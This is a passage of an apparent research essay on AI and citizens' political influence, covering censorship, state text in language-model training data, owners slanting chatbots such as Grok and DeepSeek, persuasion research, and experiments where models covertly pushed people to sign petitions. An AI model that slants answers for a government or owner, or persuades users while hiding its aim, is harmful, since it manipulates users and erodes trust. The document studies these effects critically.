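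Elite students in Beijing are not typical Chinese citizens, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out before the final survey. Outside media don't always turn people against a regime, as a later section shows with West German television in East Germany. The experiment still shows that a government can keep people ignorant without making information hard to get. Yang told the American Economic Association that researchers had treated censorship as a problem of supply and needed to consider demand too. A chatbot that waits for questions would leave demand for the missing news unchanged, much as free access did. One that volunteered the news could raise it, as the quizzes did.

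### Changing the subject

Governments can also distract people. Many journalists and scholars believed that China paid people to argue online with the government's critics, and called them the "50c party" after a rumor that they earned 50 Chinese cents per post. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this belief using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southeastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts that people had reported to the office as completed work. Nearly all came from government agencies, whose staff apparently wrote them as part of their jobs.

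King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80 percent of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Because the posters might have reported only their most cheerful work, King and colleagues also examined everything 498 of the accounts had published on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Of those posts, 51 percent were cheerleading and about 6 percent were argument. Extrapolating to the whole country, they estimated that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year.

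The posts came in bursts. Soon after riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the Zhanggong office reported creating hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". King and colleagues infer that the government wants to distract people from events that could prompt protests. This fits their earlier finding that China's censors allow much criticism of officials but remove posts that could lead to collective action. However, the emails never state the purpose outright, and King and colleagues did not measure whether readers were distracted.

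Distraction could work without changing anyone's opinion. As in Granovetter's model, people can't be drawn into a protest they don't see, even if they all privately agree with the protesters.

### What AI adds

King and colleagues found that people, not bots, wrote the posts they studied. Language models could now write such posts cheaply, which would leave a ruler more money to spend on living standards or on buying off the elite.

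AI could also send different people different messages. In the state television example, suppose half of the citizens will accept the ruler only if they see at least a 60 percent chance that the ruler is competent, and the other half require 80 percent. A single broadcaster does best by covering up a quarter of failures, which convinces both groups 62.5 percent of the time. A chatbot that messaged each group privately could convince the first group 83 percent of the time and the second 62.5 percent, for an average of 73 percent. The gain would disappear if the groups compared answers, because a competent ruler never gets bad news in this example, so one bad answer would reveal that the ruler is incompetent.

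The most direct evidence that AI already helps an autocracy concerns surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and co-authors studied purchases of facial-recognition AI by local governments in China. They found that unrest led governments to buy more of it, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But cameras that identify protesters deter them through the risk of arrest, so any acquiescence they produce comes from fear and does not require anyone to think better of the government.

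In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that states can influence the information AI gives people. They collected Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and articles from an official app that teaches Xi's doctrines, then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million documents matched. This was 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the topic. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would leave most of this text in place.

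To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained a small version of Llama 2, a model that researchers can download and modify. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it is not and described China as a "people's democracy".

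Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the commercial models were trained on, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in different languages. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English, and the pattern held for questions from real users. Across 37 countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language, commercial models portrayed governments more favorably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues concede that each result could have a more innocent explanation. For example, people writing in Chinese may be warmer about China. The Llama experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text.

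Co-author Messing (2026) repeated several of the tests on current models in an informal update. All the models still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

Waight and colleagues think that this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments wrote for newspaper readers, and AI companies collected the text. But the influence separates claims from their source, so a citizen who would discount a party newspaper may hear the same claim from an American company's chatbot and take it for an independent view. She is then like the citizens in the example who trust a newspaper that the ruler has secretly gagged. None of these tests measured whether users believed the answers, which the later section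 on chatbots and persuasion covers.

A model's owner can act much faster. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in January 2025 whose answers closely matched the Chinese government's positions. Messing compared nine current models and found that that model's successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was the most favorable to China in both English and Chinese.

Private owners have done this too. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed Grok's instructions and called the change unauthorized. In June, Musk publicly objected to one of Grok's answers about political violence and promised to work on it. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok posted praise of Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction.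 Google's Gemini had earlier produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, apparently because Google had overcorrected for bias. Google suspended the feature after users publicized the pictures.

People noticed the changes to Grok because the results were absurd. But if an owner made a model slightly more favorable to one government, or slightly less likely to mention a protest, no single conversation would look absurd. There is no good evidence that anyone has used a chatbot this way to keep citizens from resisting a loss of influence, though the Grok episodes show that trying would take little effort.

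### Fear and rival sources

Critics of the theory can point out that informational autocrats still repress people. Among the dictators who took office in the 2000s, 44 percent held more than 100 political prisoners at their peak, and 74 percent faced allegations of torturing dissidents. If a few dozen arrests are enough to frighten everyone else, low violence may only show that rulers now need less of it to create fear. Approval ratings can't rule this out, because frightened people may tell pollsters they approve.

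Chen and Yang's experiment counts against fear as the main reason their students ignored foreign news. A $2.50 prize should not persuade anyone to take a serious political risk. In the first survey, Chen and Yang also asked students whether they completely trusted the central government. An estimated 69.7 percent did not when their individual answers were hidden within a count of several statements, compared with 68.9 percent when they answered openly. So these students were not pretending to trust their rulers, at least in 2015.

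Some of these regimes have since gone back to ruling through open fear. In an interview with the American Economic Association about the 2019 article, Treisman described Russia as having few political prisoners by twentieth-century standards, though somewhat more repressive than before. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia introduced prison sentences of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about its army, and shut down or blocked most of its remaining independent media. Turkey had already detained tens of thousands of people after a coup attempt in 2016. Guriev and Treisman's theory allows for such reversals, but the reversals suggest that a ruler may give up on persuasion as soon as he faces something he can't explain away. Years of managed news may still have made Russia's return to repression easier, because by 2022 it had few independent outlets and opposition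 groups left to suppress.

The most important objection for AI is that democracies have rival sources of information. No democratic government controls all the chatbots, and Guriev and Treisman's own model implies that manipulation fails where many people are well informed and the media are hard to monopolize. But rival sources help only if citizens use them, and most of the Beijing students did not, even when access was free. Rival chatbots may also share a slant if companies train them on the same web text. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Democracies can pass laws against owners who manipulate users, as a later section discusses, but an unintended slant is harder to prohibit.

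Guriev and Treisman think that growth and recession can both threaten an informational autocrat. Growth enlarges the educated class, making that class more expensive to silence, and a recession is hard to hide from people who have lost their jobs. As long as incomes held up, a ruler could probably hide citizens' loss of political influence for much longer than he could hide a recession.

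## The view that mass persuasion rarely works

Skeptics of mass persuasion argue that researchers have looked for large effects of political messages since the 1940s and have seldom found them. Research from before AI found that political messages usually change votes and opinions very little, a finding called the *minimal-effects baseline*. If AI is no exception, someone who slants a chatbot or floods a country with generated posts will mostly be wasting money. Rulers who pay for propaganda nevertheless expect it to work, and so do many people who worry about persuasive AI.

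### From Erie County to 49 field experiments

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his team interviewed about 600 residents of Erie County, Ohio, monthly during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. In *The People's Choice*, Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet reported that the campaign had reinforced the existing choice of 53 percent of these residents and converted only 8 percent from one party to the other. But everyone in Erie County lived through the campaign, so the study could not show how people would have voted without it.

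By the 2000s, most reviews of the research had rejected the idea of minimal effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017) revived it in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. They objected that most of the evidence for large effects came from studies without random assignment, from primaries, or from surveys taken long before election day. They collected 40 field experiments in which real US campaigns sent mail, phoned, knocked on doors or ran advertisements, while some voters, usually chosen at random, received none of this.

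| Contest and timing | Average effect on the vote (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

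According to the first row, contact near a general election persuades about one voter in 800. The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the largest effect in that range is about one voter in 175.

Few of these experiments had measured face-to-face conversation precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies with Working America, an organization that canvasses door to door. In the experiments, voters first joined what looked like an unrelated online survey. Canvassers then talked with some of them about the candidates and with others about something else, and later surveys compared the two groups. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations (SD), indistinguishable from zero.

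The canvassers were competent. They moved support by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary and raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, their visits in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by about six points, but that gain had vanished by election day. When they repeated the visits in the final weeks, the visits had no effect even at first.

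### Advertisements and feeds

Averages near zero could hide large effects that cancel out, for instance if an advertisement attracted Democrats and repelled Republicans. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, tested for this during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed people in a new, nationally representative sample of Americans either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. The project covered 49 campaign advertisements, 59 experiments and 34,000 people.

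On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 moving by one point. The effect on intended votes, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The effects varied little between attack and promotional advertisements, early and late in the year, or battleground and other states. Coppock and colleagues therefore doubt that campaigns gain much by tailoring advertisements to particular audiences. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured actual votes instead of survey answers. They ran online advertisements in randomly chosen precincts, which received more than 1.1 million views, and again found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

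The largest experiments on social media took place around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, and replaced some users' usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarization did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and showed some of them about a third less content from like-minded sources. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

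Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2024) went further. They recruited 19,857 people who used Facebook and 15,585 who used Instagram, and paid some of them, chosen at random, to leave the platform for the last six weeks of the campaign. The effects on polarization, turnout and opinions of the candidates were all close to zero.

However, participants who left Facebook or Instagram took less part in politics, mainly online. In another of the 2023 experiments, users whose feeds contained no reshared posts knew less about the news, although their opinions did not change. Whether citizens notice a loss of influence and organize against it depends more on their knowledge and participation than on which candidate they prefer. Social media seems to have slightly increased both knowledge and participation, which fits poorly with the idea that it pacifies people.

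The experiments also changed individual feeds for a few months while users' friends, newspapers and politicians stayed the same, so they cannot show what a country would be like if ranked feeds had never existed. Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study, which made the usual feed somewhat atypical. An experiment on X's feed, described in a later section, did find a change in opinions.

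### Why messages fail

Most political messages never get anyone's attention. For example, the Beijing students who ignored foreign news had free access to it and had only to click. But inattention cannot fully explain why persuasion rarely works, because even people who receive a message mostly don't change their minds. This was true of the voters Working America's canvassers spoke to in person, and of the viewers in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, over 90 percent of whom remembered seeing a campaign advertisement.

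Kalla and Broockman attribute this largely to what voters already know. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have learned from the news most of what they care to remember about the candidates. Party labels explain much of the rest, since a voter who agrees with her party on nearly everything has little reason to desert it over one more fact. Persuasion works better in ballot measures and primaries, where voters don't have party labels to guide them.

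Opponents also respond to a campaign's arguments, and a voter who has heard both sides is harder to move by stressing one of them, because she already has the other side's considerations in mind. An older criticism of minimal-effects research held that each campaign's advertising has a powerful effect but that the two effects cancel out in the final result. This cannot explain the zero effects that Kalla and Broockman found, because an opponent who didn't know which voters were in the experiment could not reply only to those whom the canvassers had tried to persuade. If there is any cancellation, it happens in each voter's mind before the canvasser arrives.

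When persuasion does occur, it tends to fade. In an experiment with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas, television advertising raised his support by about five points, and the gain was gone within a week.

People also distrust anyone who is trying to win their vote. This protects them against propaganda, though it makes them suspicious of accurate warnings too.

### Getting heard

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, applies these findings to language models. He and his colleague Sacha Altay expect AI's effect on elections to remain limited. They accept that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments, but doubt that the effect will be as strong elsewhere, because political views are hard to shift, people are skeptical of political messages, and every message competes with countless others for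 attention. They also think AI gives the makers of misinformation only a limited advantage.

In his 2026 article, Simon calls being persuasive the "easy" part and getting people's attention the difficult part. Researchers pay participants to argue with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who will do it unpaid, and those who volunteer may already agree with the campaign. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is limited even though the conversation itself costs almost nothing.

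The argument applies well to a campaign that has to find voters, but less well to the owner of a chatbot that people use every day, who already has their attention. Simon expects people to discount unwelcome information from chatbots, as they do with politicians and newspapers. But they can only do this if they notice the political message, and someone asking for help with a tax form may not be looking for one.

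Simon worries more about trust in institutions. Many people already expect AI to make government and the news media worse. If officials, parties and newspapers use it carelessly, citizens may conclude that these institutions no longer work, or that politicians are using AI to rig elections, even if hardly any are. He also thinks elected leaders who break the law and go unpunished are a much bigger danger to democracy than persuasive AI.

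A loss of trust could make citizens either more or less likely to demand political correction. Some people who stop trusting a government will organize against it. Others will decide that voting and protest are pointless, and hopeless people acquiesce as readily as contented ones. They could give up without being persuaded of anything about a candidate or a policy.

### What the experiments leave untested

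Most of this research tests whether one more message changes voters' choice between two known candidates. A slow transfer of authority to AI systems would be different because few voters would have a settled view of it, and the parties might not have taken sides.

Persuasion has larger effects where voters know less. Besides the results for ballot measures, Kalla and Broockman found that a flyer left at the door in North Carolina moved support by about 0.18 standard deviations in a nonpartisan Supreme Court race, compared with 0.07 in the race for governor. Political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that television advertising between 2000 and 2018 had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential races. They also conceded, as quoted in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, that there are "significant limitations" to what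 anyone knows about advertising and election results. Still, three points on a ballot measure is a modest effect and doesn't support fears of irresistible persuasion.

Influence that runs in one direction is harder to study. *Partisan "New Media" and Opinion Change, 2002-2004* quotes John Zaller as a critic of the minimal-effects view. He concluded in 1996 that mass communication powerfully shapes the attitudes of people exposed to it. On his account, this power is hard to see in elections because each side has it. If every popular chatbot left out the same kind of news, no rival message would offset the omission. The effect would also be hard to detect in an experiment, because experiments compare people who were exposed to an influence with people who were not, and here everyone would have been exposed.

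The fading of persuasive effects also protects people less from a constant source than from a campaign. Suppose that each message moves average opinion by 0.7 points and that half of any change disappears within a week. One message a week would never move opinion by more than 1.4 points, but one a day would eventually hold it about seven points from where it started. This assumes that the hundredth message works as well as the first, which is doubtful. Kalla and Broockman, and Coppock and colleagues, note that they measured single contacts or advertisements, and that many tiny effects might add up.

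AI might also make it easier to find the few people who can be persuaded. After its early experiments in 2016, Working America concentrated on the voters who had responded best. Kalla and Broockman estimate in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) that this targeting gained 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race, though the estimate comes from comparisons without random assignment. Experiments like Working America's were too expensive for most campaigns, but a company whose AI system has millions of conversations a day could run them continually.

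In *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, Bennett and Iyengar (2008) question whether theories from Lazarsfeld's time still fit a much-changed society. The voters Lazarsfeld studied had few news sources and made sense of the news through churches, unions and parties. As people left those groups and gained more channels, they increasingly chose their own news, or none. Bennett and Iyengar expected this to make media effects on the whole public harder to produce and measure. Apathy could still grow, however, because people who once saw the news only because nothing else was on could now avoid it.

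R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010 that strengthening someone's existing attitude is also an effect, and that Bennett and Iyengar had given it too little weight. In their rejoinder, *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, Bennett and Iyengar maintained that audiences increasingly select themselves. The later experiments by Coppock and colleagues support neither side completely. The researchers chose what participants watched and the effects were still small, so self-selection cannot be the only reason that advertising does so little. But assigning the advertisements removed the choice that Bennett and Iyengar thought mattered most, and none of the advertisements was designed to make people stop caring about politics.

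Interest in politics may be easier to change than opinions about it. In the autumn of 2016, canvassers got people to the polls without changing how they voted, and leaving Facebook changed how much people participated in politics but not what they thought of the candidates. So an AI system might reduce political participation without persuading anyone, merely by giving people something better to do.

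The view that mass persuasion rarely works also applies to efforts to make citizens resist. If it is correct, warnings about a loss of political influence will rarely change minds, and persuading the public to take power back may be as hard as it would be for AI to persuade them to give it up.

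## The view that AI makes citizens better able to object

A movement to reverse a loss of influence can sometimes succeed without changing minds. Many people already object to something their government does but have never acted, because finding the facts takes an evening, the complaint form is confusing, or nobody has asked them to join in. Optimists about AI expect it to reduce these obstacles. A chatbot can explain a bill, set out the arguments on both sides, turn a grievance into a formal letter, and help someone recruit neighbors.

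People already use chatbots to understand politics and write about it, though one study found that they rarely use them to organize. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used language models to classify 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. About 3.9 percent touched on politics, defined broadly enough to include dealings with public agencies. In 64.7 percent of the political messages, users wanted information or an explanation. Another 13.0 percent involved drafting or editing text, and 11.8 percent involved summarizing, translating or otherwise processing documents. Mobilization, party organizing and explicit help with agencies or the law together made up just over 1 percent. The people in these collections are not a representative sample.

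### Finding out

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people just after Britain's 2024 election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They report that as many as 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

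They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people, who rated true and false statements about four political issues, researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. In both groups, belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, with almost no difference between the groups. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average and search users about 20. In a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to argue for one side or to agree with the user's existing views made no measurable difference to what people learned. A later section covers other experiments in which chatbots did change people's opinions.

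These results suggest that replacing search engines with chatbots does little harm to political knowledge, but they don't suggest that it helps much. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also included a group with no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than that group, but only about as much as people who used Google. If this finding holds, the main gain over the internet people already have is speed, unless chatbots attract people who would never have searched.

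In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 election and gave half of them a chatbot that drew its answers from the state's voter guide, and the other half the guide itself. Chatbot users answered detailed questions 18 percent more accurately, were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer, and were 73 percent more likely to look into other ballot measures. But a week later, when everyone took a quiz without either aid, the two groups scored the same. The chatbot also had no clear effect on whether people reported voting.

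BallotBot therefore made facts easier to look up without leaving people better informed. That may be enough for a voter filling in a ballot at home, but it helps much less with noticing a gradual loss of influence, because people don't look up a change they don't suspect.

The benefits may also go mostly to people who already feel capable in politics. Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analyzed 397 conversations about politics in the United States and India between a tutoring chatbot and 152 people. Longer conversations were associated with larger gains in knowledge among people who felt able to understand and take part in politics, and among those whose messages showed more reflection. Among other participants, length had no clear association with learning. When more of the chatbot's text was explanation, people became more confident but did not learn more.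 These are associations within a single study session, so they don't show that longer conversations caused the learning.

Other studies are less discouraging. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. People with moderately high political interest were more likely than the most interested to report a large gain in knowledge, though they were judging their own learning. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used one. BallotBot made further information seem to take less effort to get for voters who had known little at the start, but only if the researchers told them how well they had done with it.

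The largest inequality probably arises earlier, in who asks a chatbot political questions at all. These studies mostly removed this inequality, because the researchers chose the topics and gave every participant a chatbot. Outside a study, many people might never ask, just as most of Chen and Yang's students ignored foreign news.

### Putting a grievance in writing

Genuine complaints often fail because the people making them don't know the procedure. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which presents a chatbot for Indian consumers, notes that authorities frequently reject complaints because people file them in the wrong jurisdiction or miss a legal requirement. AI can help with this, and British public bodies report that residents are using it on a large scale.

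Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays *Guardian* reporting, quotes the head of an association of council lawyers, who says complaints to councils used to run to about two pages and most are now around ten times as long. A caseworker for a Labour member of parliament estimates that half of the office's emails involve AI. Many complaints concern missed bin collections or planning decisions, and some cite laws from other countries or laws that do not exist.

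Some of these complaints are valid, however. Thomas reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that the leader of the council in Newport, Wales, said valid complaints thought to be AI-assisted had recently risen by 90 percent and non-valid ones by 77 percent. Officials can only guess which letters involved AI, and the percentages don't show how many complaints there were of each kind. Still, the figures suggest that AI helped people with real grievances at least as much as it helped people without them.

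Officials may not act on the letters. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* points out that writing a complaint used to take time and some expertise, which deterred people from sending spurious ones. Officials now have far more to read and no extra money for the work. Ceredigion council in Wales has extended its deadline for acknowledging information requests from two working days to five, according to The National Wales' *Ceredigion Council warns AI‑generated complaints may mislead* (2026). One parliamentary office has stopped answering "click to write to your MP" campaigns so that it can deal with individual letters, UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* reports. The law gives people who use AI some protection, because Britain's information regulator says that a request drafted by AI still counts as a request.

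Better writing may also lose its value once everyone has it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares petitions written before and after a petition website introduced an AI writing tool. Human raters' average score for writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43, but the petitions did no better. Well-written petitions had tended to succeed more often before the tool arrived, but afterwards good writing predicted success only weakly, or even predicted failure. One plausible explanation is that a polished petition no longer shows that its author cared enough to work on it.

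So AI can increase demand for correction without producing any correction. Demand might then fall again, because people may stop writing letters if no one answers them.

### Agreeing with opponents

Opposition to a loss of influence that affects nearly everyone needs to come from more than one party, but people who dislike each other organize poorly together. Researchers have tried to use AI to find positions that a divided group can share and to make its members dislike each other less.

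The best-known system for finding shared positions is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes how one language model drafts group statements from participants' opinions and another predicts which statements they will endorse. Participants criticize a draft, and the system revises it. In a large British study, more than 56 percent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the statements took account of dissenting views.

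That study measured whether people liked a statement, not whether they acted on it. They may not have believed all of it, because the system looks for "common ground", which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines as what people accept for the sake of a conversation, not necessarily as a deep conviction. *Habermolt* (2026) also points out that AI saves the mediator work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

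Volpe argues that designing a system to maximize consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that technical solutions of this kind take the politics out of political disputes. These criticisms matter for political correction because a council could use such a system to turn complaints at an angry meeting into a mild statement acceptable to everyone, although residents could also use it to agree on demands.

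AI can also help people who disagree talk to each other. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) reports an early experiment in which an assistant suggested rewordings to people arguing about politics online, who could accept, edit or ignore each one. The paper found that the conversations improved and that participants became more committed to democratic reciprocity, which roughly means giving opponents the respect one expects from them.

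More recent experiments replace the opponent with a chatbot. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans talk to chatbots that played a typical member of the other party. In one of their five studies, participants then chose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of that party and three minutes of contemplating their own death. Sixty-seven percent of those who had talked to the chatbot about immigration chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. In another study, Democrats felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans right after the chat, but only 0.05 SD warmer a week later, indistinguishable from zero.

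Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found a similar pattern among 1,983 Americans. Chatbots narrowed the gap between how warmly participants felt toward their own party and toward the other one, especially when a chatbot affiliated with the other party agreed with them. Their positions did not change, and nearly all the effects had vanished a month later. When a chatbot affiliated with their own party disagreed with them, the gap narrowed mostly because they felt cooler toward that party. This might not help citizens correct a loss of influence at all, since parties are among the groups that get people to act.

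Reducing animosity may not require a chatbot. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 527 Americans, found that arguing with AI reduced animosity no more overall than writing an essay alone. People who defended their own view against the chatbot also ended up about 0.35 SD less supportive of democratic norms than people who defended theirs in an essay. Only 58 participants wrote essays, though, so this result needs repeating.

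### From agreement to action

The best evidence that AI can move people to act comes from two experiments with real petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both experiments. Each participant had a text conversation with a leading AI model, lasting about seven minutes on average. Outside the control group, the researchers told the model to get the participant to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition, but the researchers counted people as having signed only if they went to the petition page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the sponsoring organization and submitted the form.

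The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. By comparison, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact shortly before a general election shifted the vote by about a tenth of a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much people supported each petition, and found that the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with so few data points a moderate link remains possible. By a standard calculation, the true correlation in the first experiment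 could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55.

Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting people to sign, raising signatures by 16.2 points. Having people plan when, where and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the techniques raised them by 23.7.

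The conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as the difference between persuading and mobilizing.

One of the petitions called for seats in parliament to match how people vote, and another opposed facial recognition. People who already agreed with either petition had noticed a problem and minded it, but had done nothing. A short conversation was often enough to get them to act, which bears directly on demand for political correction. In Granovetter's terms, the conversation lowered their thresholds for acting without changing their opinions. Research on minimal effects mostly measures opinions and vote choice, so it would miss this change.

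### Cheap actions and chosen causes

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, and they warn that it may be hard to get the same level of attention outside a paid survey. Signing a petition also takes little effort. The first experiment included a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the petition's sponsor. The persuasive conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Donations to the sponsor rose by eight pence. If the effect shrinks this much when an action is merely boring, it may be very small for a strike or an illegal march. Petitions can still help organizers by giving them a list of people to contact about more demanding actions.

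The participants in these experiments hadn't asked for help with a cause. The researchers chose the petitions and wrote the instructions, and a government or company could write different ones to recruit signatures for its own policies or direct discontented citizens toward causes that don't threaten it. The models also hid their purpose, so participants couldn't discount what they heard as advocacy. This makes the method closer to manipulation than to open persuasion, even when the petition is worthy.

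The experiments did not test whether a chatbot could talk supporters out of signing. Planning, imagined regret and appeals to identity are general techniques, and might also work to discourage people from signing. A chatbot that discouraged action would have fewer people to influence, because most people weren't going to act anyway, but a movement depends at the start on the few who were.

Mobilization has one advantage over persuasion when both sides use AI. Opposing arguments can cancel out in a voter's mind, but rival recruiters reach different people, so both sides can gain active supporters. Citizens who want their influence back would benefit only if someone ran a chatbot on their behalf or if they asked an ordinary one for help with organizing. Zu found that people hardly ever ask for such help.

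## When a change of preferences counts as a loss

People who never ask a chatbot for help with organizing may have nothing to complain about, or they may have stopped minding things they would once have resisted. Teachers, friends, novels and election campaigns change what people want all the time, and hardly anyone calls that harm, so telling a loss of this kind from ordinary change requires a test.

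### One silence, several explanations

Political scientists once looked for power mainly in open disputes. In his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, Robert Dahl examined whose preferences won when people disagreed over key issues, and found that different groups won on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that powerful people can also keep complaints from reaching a vote. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that power can even shape what people notice and want, so that they never form the complaint. He later wrote that this can happen without anyone intending it.

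Anyone could use Lukes's claim to describe any satisfied population as dominated. To use it responsibly, a researcher needs evidence of what people would otherwise have wanted.

Gaventa (1982), in *Power and Powerlessness*, looked for such evidence in the Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia. One multinational company held most of the valley's land and coal, as *Extending Gaventa* describes, and for long periods the mostly poor residents did little to challenge it. Gaventa argued that earlier defeats had taught them that challenges were useless, and that people who always expect to lose eventually stop thinking about what they would demand. Some residents rebelled when the hold of the powerful weakened, which suggests that they had not been satisfied all along.

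However, Gaventa and Schwartzman found in *Power and Just Transitions* that new forms of power emerged as coal declined while old ones remained, so nobody has seen what the valley's residents would want without either. Resistance in the region has also been more widespread than outsiders assume. When Gaventa returned to his study in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019), he complained that commentators on Appalachian support for Donald Trump overlook this resistance, past and present.

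James Scott thought observers mistook oppressed people's public deference for acceptance. *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) draws on studies of slaves, serfs, India's lowest castes and prisoners, who deferred to their masters in public and voiced dissent where their masters could not hear it. Scott argued that they kept quiet in public to survive and had never stopped objecting. He allowed that people might come to accept their position if they were isolated from one another and closely watched. Someone who takes her grievances to a company's chatbot instead of her neighbors is closer to that exception than a village serf was.

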